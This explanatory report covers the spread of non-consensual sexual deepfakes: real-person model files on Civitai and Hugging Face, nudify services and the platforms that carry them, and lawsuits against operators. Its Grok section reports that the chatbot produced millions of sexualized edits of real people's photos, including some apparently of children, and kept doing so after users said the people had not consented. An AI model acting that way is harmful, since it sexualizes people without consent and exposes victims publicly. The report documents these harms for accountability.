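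Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both platforms. They manually judged whether each variant's name and description pointed to a real person. About 2,080 did, and 96% of those depicted women. On Civitai, 18% of the variants they checked depicted real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because they selected files differently on the two sites.

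Many of the most popular models depict actresses and singers, but the 100 most downloaded celebrity models account for under a tenth of all celebrity-model downloads. The other downloads are spread over tens of thousands of files, some of which depict people who are hardly famous. More than 1,000 carried a tag for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux with open weights. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better base model encouraged people to make more of these files, although other causes are possible.

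Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images with the models, so they could not show how many can produce convincing intimate images or how many people used them that way. About 15% of the celebrity models had a tag suggesting sex appeal, but well under 1% had a tag for nudity. The researchers suspect that uploaders play down a model's purpose to stay within the platform's rules.

The study is least informative about minors. Hawkins and colleagues recorded the apparent gender of the people depicted but not their age, and uploaders have good reason not to mention that a person is under eighteen. The researchers came across no model designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and thought Civitai enforced its ban on such models well. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for abuse images and removing five to ten such models a month. But the researchers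 also expected people to share these models in more restricted places, and the IWF's analysts later found this happening on the dark web.

Wagner and Cetinic searched some of Civitai's most downloaded files for the captions that makers had used in training. About 5.6% of the files with readable captions included labels that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors. Many of these labels may describe drawings, because much of the captioning software got its vocabulary from an anime website. The software can also apply labels wrongly. The finding shows that checking only names and preview pictures can miss warning signs in the training data, though it does not show what the files can produce.

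### Paying for a likeness

From late 2023, Civitai's users could also commission files from each other. A user posted a request, called a bounty, and offered virtual currency bought with real money, which others competed to earn by fulfilling the request. Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty for a person with no significant public presence online.

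*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analyzes 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for an add-on file, which people can reuse and share, and 30% were for a picture. Nearly half were for adult content, and that share rose over time. The average payment for adult content was $6.

Software and a human reviewer identified 323 bounties for real people, 289 of them for women. They classed only 24 of the 323 as adult, which is probably too few. The software rejected the most explicit pictures, so for bounties that Civitai had already rated as adult, it identified real people from the text alone. A request with modest example pictures usually counted as safe for work, even though the winning file might be just as useful for making sexual images.

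Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote their paper. They do not compare the number of new bounties before and after the ban, so its effect is unknown. Civitai had a notice that only work-safe, non-commercial pictures of the person were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 86% of the safe-for-work bounties for real people but on only 14 of the 24 adult ones.

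### The payment companies' demands

Before 2025, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed AI models of them if the preview pictures were modest. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole because anyone who downloaded a model could use it for anything.

Civitai had already faced pressure from OctoML, the business partner that supplied the computing for the image generator on its site. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML's executives said that some of the images the company was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography." Both companies then introduced new safeguards.

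In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had still lost its card processor and would stop taking cards on May 23.

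On 22 May, the day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and picture of a real person, however innocent. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described this as a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners", to be met within the week. Civitai was looking for a new processor because the old one had already decided to leave.

Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and 404 Media had been reporting on the site for more than a year, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the payment companies. But Civitai had long defended models of real people, and its prospective payment partners set its deadline, which is good evidence that they at least determined the timing. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July a rival site, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity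 models because of pressure from payment processors.

Civitai enforced the new ban thoroughly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Wagner and Cetinic, reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had been uploading nearly 2,400 celebrity models a month at the end of 2024. At that rate, the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted would have grown to about 46,000 by late May, so Civitai seems to have removed nearly everything it had identified as depicting a real person.

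The ban's effect on how many images people made is much less certain. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would make non-consensual images significantly harder to create, at least temporarily, but nobody has measured whether it did. By the time of the ban, people had downloaded the celebrity models about 15 million times, and those copies still worked.

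### Civitai after the ban

Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (November 2025) describes the company's new approach to moderation. At the start of 2025, Civitai relied on patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, and on add-on files that stopped models from combining certain kinds of content. A user who downloads the base model can leave those add-ons out. By November, Civitai was also checking text and pictures, looking for the likenesses of real people, and using Thorn's technology to detect abuse images. Volunteers were supplying millions of ratings a month. Civitai does not mention any method of examining a model's weights, so an uploader who provides a harmless description and harmless pictures might still get a harmful file past these checks.

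The company credits these changes with bringing back card payments. These returned in October 2025 through the processor Stripe, but only on a separate version of the site for safe-for-work content, which Civitai gave its own virtual currency. The adult content seems to have moved to another site. Sogni, a competitor, states in its advertisement *Civitai alternative* that Civitai moved the content in April 2026 and that the other site accepts only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* shows that a second site was in use in mid-2026 but does not confirm how people pay there.

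If the competitor is right, the card companies no longer have to handle payments for Civitai's adult content, but they have also lost most of their influence over it. They can pressure a business by cutting it off only while it still hopes to get its card payments back.

### The files that moved to Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to save their files before it removed them, and some users organized a wider effort to copy models to Hugging Face. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. That is at least a tenth of the 50,000, and the saved models may have been the most popular. Uploaders had given the copies generic names that hid whom they depicted, which made them harder for moderators to spot and for casual users to find. The ban may therefore still have deterred people unwilling to make much effort.

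It is less clear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all of these models. 404 Media found a rule against sexual content created without consent, but nothing that explicitly prohibited models of real people. The wording may have changed between the two accounts, or the researchers and the reporters may have interpreted it differently. Under the narrower rule, a moderator would have to show that a file is for sexual content, which is difficult when the file has a generic name.

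Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article appeared. It also found at least one model intended for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of a real actress. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so the problem existed there well before Civitai's ban added to it.

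A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any such content they found. She did not answer a question about whether the company was looking for these models itself. Transformer then sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of the models but not banned the most prolific uploaders. Nobody has reported how long the rest stayed up.

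A year later, the site drew criticism again. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by AI Forensics, a European watchdog. Seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked to. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than the nine. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that the same investigation found most of the site's models would make non-consensual deepfakes. A test of nine popular tools can't support a claim about more than a million models, most of which don't make pictures. But it does show that widely used tools still had serious gaps in July 2026.

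### How much this matters in schools

None of the public accounts of the school cases mentions an add-on file. Making one of a particular classmate requires training on a set of photographs, whereas a nudify service can work from a single photograph. Civitai's ban on real people's likenesses therefore probably protected actresses and influencers more than pupils.

Files that make a model better at depicting naked bodies are more relevant to schools, because they can be used with a photograph of anyone. In January 2025, one of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai was openly intended for nudification. It had more than 360,000 downloads, compared with an average of about 430 per celebrity model. The likeness ban announced in May 2025 would not cover a file like this, because it depicts no particular person.

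According to Kale and colleagues, operators of nudify services optimize models for removing clothing and swapping faces. They could take a suitable file from a sharing platform instead of training a model themselves. Download counts do not show how often this happens, because they also include people using a file at home. Removing these files now would make more work for new operators and might make it harder for existing ones to get improved versions.

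## Nudify services and the companies that carry them

Nudify services sell the output of altered models to people without the skill to run one. They rely on much larger companies for hosting, sign-in, search results, advertising and app stores. Since 2024, those companies and several authorities have taken down thousands of advertisements, dozens of apps and at least eleven websites. There is little sign that fewer people use the services as a result.

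### What the customer buys

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful description of the business. The researchers collected the names of 24 websites from campaign groups and from articles that rank such tools. Four had gone offline by July 2024, when the team went through the other 20 as a new customer would, noting what each site advertised, when it asked for an account and how it took payment. They never uploaded a photograph, because that would have meant giving someone's picture to the operators. The study therefore describes what the sites advertised, which may differ from what they delivered.

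Nineteen of the twenty sites specialized in images of women. Eighteen sites used AI to replace the clothed body in the photograph the customer uploaded with a generated naked one. One put the person's face on another body, and one passed the photograph to a human editor, who used AI tools and charged $20. Nine sites also offered to show the person in a sexual scene. Excluding the human editor, the sites charged an average of 31 cents a picture on their cheapest paid plans. Eight sites gave away nude pictures but blurred them or covered them with a large watermark to get customers to pay.

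The sites did almost nothing to protect the person in the photograph. Ten sites stated somewhere that the customer needed that person's consent. Seven stated that the person had to be an adult, but only in their terms of service. None checked either point. Fourteen asked customers to confirm their own age with one click.

A larger survey two years later found the same laxity. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online abuse, found 181 websites that could make sexualized pictures from a photograph of a real person. On 1 April 2026, 163 of them were accessible in Britain, where pornography sites have had to run effective age checks since July 2025. Two ran such checks, 61 had only a button to click, and 100 had no age check.

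Many of the services pay other people to find customers. Eight of the twenty sites in the earlier study had affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed their terms paid affiliates 25% to 50% of the revenue from each new customer. Five gave ordinary users free pictures for bringing in someone new. Five sold other businesses automated access to their model, for between $20 and $299, and let them sell the results under another name. A reseller can therefore open a nudify website without its own model or any knowledge of how one works.

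### What is known about the models

Because of this reselling, several websites may depend on one model, and a website's owner may not know which one. Many of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied mentioned being built on open-source models, though the study does not list them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says that such tools typically use general-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but it generated no pictures with the 181 sites and did not match any of them to a model. Both studies therefore suggest, but don't prove, that open-weight models power many of these services.

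Watermarks might help investigators identify the service that made an image, if not the model. Seven of the twenty sites marked their pictures and charged extra to leave the mark off. Gibson and colleagues suggest that authorities who receive reports of abusive images could use the marks to count which services produce the most. The count would miss images from customers who had paid to avoid the mark or removed it some other way. In a school case, though, even one marked picture could identify the service used, which investigators have usually not established.

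There are also fewer businesses than websites. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 of the sites in its study, it found at least twelve groups of web addresses, each apparently run by a single operator. Some operators seem to keep several sites partly so that losing one address does not close the business.

### Why the audience figures differ

The research company Graphika, which followed 34 providers, estimated that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 (Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos*). San Francisco's city attorney counted 200 million visits to sixteen sites in the first half of 2024 (The Decoder, *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*).

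In July 2025, Mantzarlis and Lakatos published *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a study of 85 sites. WIRED reported their estimate as an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. That December, Indicator reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's estimate is the largest and most recent.

| Period | Websites | What was counted | Monthly figure |
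|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 providers | Visitors | 24 million |
| January–June 2024 | 16 | Visits | about 33 million (calculated) |
| Six months to mid-2025 | 85 | Visitors | 18.5 million |
| October 2025 | 10 | Visits | more than 10 million |
| December 2025–March 2026 | 181, with no data for 21 | Visitors | 40.1 million |
| December 2025–February 2026 | The 10 largest of the 181 | Visits | about 54 million (calculated) |

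Someone who opens a site five times in a month makes five visits but counts as one visitor. But traffic companies count unique visitors separately for each site, so a person who tries three services is counted three times when researchers add the sites together. The 40.1 million figure is therefore probably well above the number of people involved.

The visitor total rose from 18.5 million to 40.1 million between the two most recent surveys, mostly because the later one counted more sites. The 85 sites in the earlier survey averaged about 218,000 visitors each, and the 160 sites with data in the later survey averaged about 251,000. The audience may have grown somewhat, but the totals don't show that it doubled.

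Traffic totals also depend on which types of site are counted. The ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey had about five times as many monthly visits as Indicator's ten had in October 2025, and growth within a few months is unlikely to explain the gap. The institute counted sites that openly advertise undressing, but also face-swapping, video and photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards, so its total includes visits from people doing ordinary photo editing.

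The institute's figures are also estimates that the analytics company SimilarWeb models from partial data. None of the totals in the table covers apps or chat bots, or shows how many visitors made an image or how many were under eighteen. The totals show little more than that the audience is in the millions.

Revenue is harder still to estimate, since outsiders have to guess how many visitors pay. WIRED reported that the 85 sites might be making up to $36 million a year. One operator claims that its affiliate programme has paid more than $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, affiliates alone have brought it at least $6.5 million in sales. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph. It put their combined revenue at $117 million, but many of those apps also have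 ordinary uses, so the figure does not measure spending on nudification alone.

### Meta's advertisements

Meta has been the main target of complaints about advertising. In June 2025 it announced new technology to detect ads for nudify apps. It also filed suit in Hong Kong against a company behind a network of nudify services, to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* says Indicator's reporting played a role in the decision to sue.

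Other advertisers kept promoting nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for eleven such tools between 10 September and early December 2025, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Its 2026 follow-up, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, reported another 11,336 since February. Indicator found fewer ads per week than in the autumn, possibly because Meta was blocking more in advance or because Indicator was missing more.

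Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the advertisements in the 2026 count. But an advertisement may run for days or weeks before Meta removes it, and Indicator says these reached millions of users. At least 5,909 of them, just over half, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Stopping a known advertiser from coming back should be easier than recognizing a new one. Meta described the findings as another case of criminals adapting to get around its moderation, and said it would review the advertisements.

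Even perfect enforcement by Meta might hardly affect the largest services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined how people reached the ten largest sites in its survey, which had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. About 52% of visits were direct, for example because someone typed the address. Another 25% came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. Facebook and Instagram together accounted for about 855,000 visits, or one in 190, and YouTube accounted for twice as many.

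Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that the advertisements mostly promote smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits a month, while the biggest services rely more on adult websites, paid promoters and returning customers. Removing the advertisements could therefore hurt small operators and newcomers without changing total traffic much.

The effect on pupils could be larger than those percentages suggest. Most of the few makers in Thorn's survey had found the technology through social media. The traffic data also record only how someone arrived on each visit, so a person who sees an advertisement one day and types in the address the next counts as a direct visitor. Advertisements may matter most to teenagers who would not otherwise have known that such tools existed.

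### The app stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported on nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores that had a total of 705 million downloads. Both companies then deleted most of them. In March, researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched the two stores for terms that nudify apps commonly use in their marketing and still found many such apps. They repeated the searches in June and found none.

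This is good evidence that a pupil searching a store for an undressing app was much less likely to find one in June than in March. It doesn't show that the stores had stopped carrying apps that could undress people in photographs, because an app can do this under an innocent description. The app in the Radnor case made photographs move and dance, and a search for undressing apps might not have found it.

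In July 2026, a month after the searches found nothing, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters. Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* that the letters concerned thirteen apps. Eight were on Apple's store and five on Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Either the searches missed these apps or the apps appeared afterward.

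The app stores seem to depend heavily on outsiders to find apps that break their rules. Google deleted three face-swapping and similar apps after Indicator asked about them, while Apple did not respond to questions about three related apps in its store. Testing what an app does with a photograph takes more work than checking its description, but the stores are better placed than journalists to do it.

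No one has published figures for how many people used these apps before and after the removals. The 705 million downloads can't be used as a baseline, because they include people who installed a photo editor for other purposes.

### Search engines

Search engines provide about a quarter of visits to the largest nudify sites, or some 13 million a month, far more than social media and display advertising combined. Some visitors search for a service by name, while others search for any nudify tool. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for common descriptions of nudify apps, all three showed links to them on the first page.

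Many of the top results were articles that ranked the tools and linked to them. They appeared in niche publications and sometimes on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. A search engine that demoted only the services would leave those articles in place. The institute also asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. Some of the companies that run those chatbots also run the search engines, so they can evidently recognize such a request.

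The institute ran this test only once, so it can't show whether search engines had improved or got worse. There also appears to be no published comparison of a nudify service's traffic before and after a search engine demoted it. The case for demotion therefore rests on the amount of traffic involved and the comparison with film piracy. This case is reasonable, and a search company could test it with data it already has.

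### Payment, sign-in and hosting

Many nudify services depend less on card companies than Civitai did. Seventeen of the twenty sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in 2024 accepted cryptocurrency, and five of those accepted nothing else. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards.

In March 2026, an automated scan by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the names or software of mainstream payment companies on dozens of the 181 sites it covered. A logo on a page doesn't prove that the company handles the payments, and the institute found no sign that the companies knew how the sites were using their services. It followed the payments on 28 sites and found that some apparent card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to see what the customer is buying. At least four of the 28 accepted a messaging app's own currency, which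 people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores, so both companies help collect money for a kind of product that they ban.

A payment company can still make a nudify service less convenient by withdrawing. A fourteen-year-old is more likely to have access to a parent's card than to have cryptocurrency. But no published study compares a nudify service's sales or traffic before and after it lost a payment company, so the size of this effect is unknown.

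Sign-in is a smaller convenience, and the available figures suggest that Google, its main provider, has not withdrawn it. Customers could use a Google account at 12 of 20 sites in July 2024, at 53 of the 85 that Mantzarlis and Lakatos reviewed in July 2025, and at six of the ten that Indicator checked that December. The samples differ, but the share was about 60% each time. Losing Google sign-in would not shut a site, since customers could register by email. But Google would lose very little by withdrawing it, and the sites would lose a familiar name that makes them look legitimate.

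Hosting and delivery are more concentrated. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, and another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. If both companies stopped serving these sites, they would disrupt nearly three quarters of the sites surveyed at once. The institute expects many operators would soon move to other providers, so the companies would have to act together and keep doing so.

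Losing a supplier can force a business to close, as happened to a site in a related trade. In May 2025, the best-known website for sharing deepfake pornography shut down permanently, saying that a critical service provider had ended its service. Indicator counts the closure as progress against the distribution of fake nudes, but says that making them is as easy as ever. The site depended on a large archive and a community built up over years, whereas a nudify service has much less to rebuild if it has to move.

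Chat bots are even easier to replace. According to a WIRED investigation cited by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Telegram tended to remove nudify bots only when journalists pointed them out, and new ones soon appeared. The institute found at least 36 such bots in March 2026.

### Taking the operators to court

San Francisco sued the operators of sixteen websites in August 2024, accusing them of breaking state and federal laws, including those on child exploitation. City officials called the lawsuit the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The defendants were in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, and many had hidden their identities.

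By June 2025, ten sites had closed. One company that had allegedly run two of them agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). In ABC7 News's *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, City Attorney David Chiu said his office tracked the sites partly by contacting companies whose search or payment services they used. A payment company's records may therefore help investigators even if withdrawing its service would not close a site.

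Progress then slowed. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and was still trying to serve one more. Two had settled, and the city expected to win against at least three others because they had not responded. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California", so some may still have been open to people elsewhere. The interview does not cover whether any of the operators opened new sites.

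The suit has not yet produced a ruling on whether the US Constitution protects any part of this business. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warn such cases could prompt First Amendment challenges. Settlements and uncontested judgments leave the question open until an operator is willing to contest a case in court and can afford to do so.

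Suing is harder for victims than for a city. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims have had virtually no legal recourse, partly because it is almost impossible to tell which website made an image. A New Jersey teenager, one of the few to have tried, sued the foreign company that allegedly runs the service a classmate had used on her photograph. According to Indicator, the service had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, the month she sued, more than twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. That figure is too early to show whether the suit had any effect, but the service had survived two years of bad publicity. Even if she wins, she may struggle to enforce a judgment abroad.

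Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got a quicker result by targeting only access from Australia. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose nudify services had featured in Australian school cases. The services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In November eSafety announced that the company had blocked Australian users. The company could still operate elsewhere, and the announcement did not establish how many Australians stopped using nudify services and how many switched to a competitor.

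### Whether total traffic fell

In May and June 2025, the deepfake pornography site closed, San Francisco announced its ten closures, Meta filed its lawsuit, and the United States passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent. According to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users*, ten nudify services were still present on mainstream platforms two weeks after the law passed, and more of them were offering short explicit videos as well as pictures.

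Traffic to the ten leading sites tracked by Indicator was 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier. This comparison is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the measures. Traffic should have fallen if they had deterred a large share of users, unless people arriving from closed services replaced those users.

One weakness of the comparison is that a list of leading sites drawn up in October would leave out any that had closed since the spring. Total traffic could therefore have fallen even though the remaining sites gained a little. To rule that out, researchers would need to choose a large group of sites in advance, follow all of them, including those that close, and add new ones as they appear. Until someone does, the best summary is that the leading services kept their audience through the busiest period of enforcement so far. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika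 report (Patane, 2026), found in March 2026 that nudify services "continue to proliferate, expand, and adapt."

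## Grok's image editing on X, from December 2025

Unlike most nudify services, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did not depend on other companies for its model or its customers. xAI built and ran the image generator, and it also owned X, the social network where Grok published the results. Between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images, of which at least 1.8 million were probably sexualized pictures of women. X then restricted the account, but users could still make sexual content in Grok's separate app. (xAI has since merged with Musk's SpaceX and now goes by the name SpaceXSI.)

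### How the product worked

xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025 with a mode for adult content. Musk promoted Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards, as Chan notes in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026). Allowing adult content need not lead to abuse, since a generator could make explicit pictures of invented adults and still refuse to undress real people. But Grok also edited photographs of real people, and late in December it apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other users had posted.

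X introduced a photo-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could also ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph. They didn't need special software or permission from the person in the picture.

Grok's account then posted the result publicly, whereas a nudify service delivers the picture to its customer, who decides whether to share it. A victim on X might discover the image when everyone else did. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualized picture of herself.

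Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and about fourteen times as many in the nine days after it. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, so the announcement doesn't establish that they caused the increase.

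Very few people seem to have been working on Grok's safety before the image editing launch. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report about internal documents, which said the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Two or three people could hardly have tested a product of this size thoroughly, though the staffing figure may leave out X's own moderators, and a larger team would not necessarily have had the authority to stop the launch.

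The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports under the act and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material on its platform a "low risk item" because the company believed its controls were managing the problem.

### Two counts of the images

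The higher of the two main estimates comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It used AI to help analyze a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The center classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, and 101 of those as likely to show children. Scaling up to the roughly 4.6 million images from those 11 days, it estimated that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children.

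Conger and colleagues used a much larger sample, 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified the images that contained women, another classified those as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. At least 41% of the images most likely sexualized women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images from the nine days after Musk's post gives 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

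The estimates of 3 million and 1.8 million differ mainly because the newspaper counted only women, while the center also counted men and children. According to The Independent, the center's own figure for women was almost two million, or about 43% of all the images. The two counts of women are therefore close, despite different methods and slightly different dates. Their closeness is reassuring because the center is an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over research on hate speech on X. An appeal against the lawsuit's dismissal was pending in January.

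Neither estimate shows how many people Grok's users targeted, since one person could appear in hundreds of pictures. The researchers also did not establish whether the people pictured had consented. Some users may have asked for altered pictures of themselves, and a picture like Musk's own would have counted as sexualized under the center's definition. But both counts exclude everything that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

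Conger and colleagues compare the totals with one of the largest forums for deepfake pornography, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison gives an idea of the scale, but the forum's videos were sexual deepfakes, while many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear. Comparing the effort needed to make the images may be more useful. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

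### How firm the figure for children is

The estimate of 23,338 images is based on 101 found in a sample. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so finding ten more or ten fewer would have changed the estimate by about 2,300.

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. For a random sample, the interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found in the sample and *n* is the number of images sampled. Here *p* is 101 ÷ 20,000, or 0.505%, and the interval runs from 0.41% to 0.60%. The center's published estimates imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so the range for sexualized images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The same calculation for all sexualized images gives 2.97 to 3.03 million, a proportionally much narrower range because the sample contained nearly 13,000 of them.

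That range accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the analysis classified every picture correctly. Age is hard to judge from a photograph, especially around eighteen, and even a low error rate would matter because adults greatly outnumbered children. If, for illustration, the analysis mistook one in every 200 sexualized adults for a child, about 64 of the 101 pictures would actually show adults, and the estimate would fall to about 8,500. If instead it recognized only two thirds of the children, the true total would be about 35,000. Having people review the flagged pictures would remove the adults but would not find children the software had missed.

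The center's definition is also much wider than a legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The center counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. An altered photograph of a child in a swimsuit could therefore qualify, whether or not a court would consider it illegal. The estimate does not support Vergnolle's claim that Grok's users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. That figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and nobody has published a count of how many of the 101 pictures met a legal definition.

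An earlier sample suggests a lower rate. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. According to Chan, 2% showed someone who appeared to be eighteen or younger, and 30 showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. That is less than a third of the 101 that the other group found in a sample of the same size. But most of the AI Forensics period came before the surge, and the two groups may have drawn the line between children and young adults differently, so the comparison can't show that requests for images of children became more common.

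Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok made a sexualized image of a child every 41 seconds, which is the same estimate expressed as a rate over the 11 days. None of these figures measures how many of the images came from pupils altering photographs of classmates. The best-documented school cases don't help estimate that number, because they all began before X launched the editing feature.

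### What the company restricted

X tightened the rules for Grok's account twice in January 2026.

| Date | New rule on X | Who could still get sexualized edits there | Separate app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January (The Independent gives 9 January) | Only users who paid for certain premium features could have images made | Paying users | No change |
| 14 January | Nobody could ask for pictures of real people in revealing clothing | Users whose requests fell just outside the rule | No change, according to Conger and colleagues |

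The company described the second change more broadly, saying that the new limits on image editing applied to all users of Grok (Reuters, *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*, 2026). It may have meant that paying users of X were no longer exempt. If it also meant the Grok app, tests contradicted it. Just over a week later, Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual content privately in the app and on the website, and Engadget mentions reports that the app was still undressing pictures of real people.

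The second rule worked better on X itself. Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of women in somewhat less revealing clothing. The rule seems to have blocked particular garments more reliably than it blocked other requests with the same purpose.

Later evidence is patchy. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February that xAI still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualized content, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. This may not breach the January rule, because the content might not show real people. Grok's behavior in a Reuters investigation is harder to excuse. It kept making sexualized images of people even after users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The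 article appeared in October but does not say when Reuters ran the test, so it doesn't show how Grok behaved by then.

Conger and colleagues say that limiting the feature to paying users significantly reduced the number of images posted on X, though they give no figure. The restriction probably caused much of the decline, since a sudden requirement to pay would be expected to exclude a great many casual users, including most fourteen-year-olds. Some of the decline might have happened anyway as the craze passed and the public outcry grew.

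This is among the clearest signs that a safeguard can reduce the circulation of these images, and X introduced it without retraining a model. It is weaker evidence about the number of victims, because nobody has published a count of the images people made privately before and after January. If someone moved from X to the app, their images would no longer be counted in the public totals, but they could still send them to a class chat.

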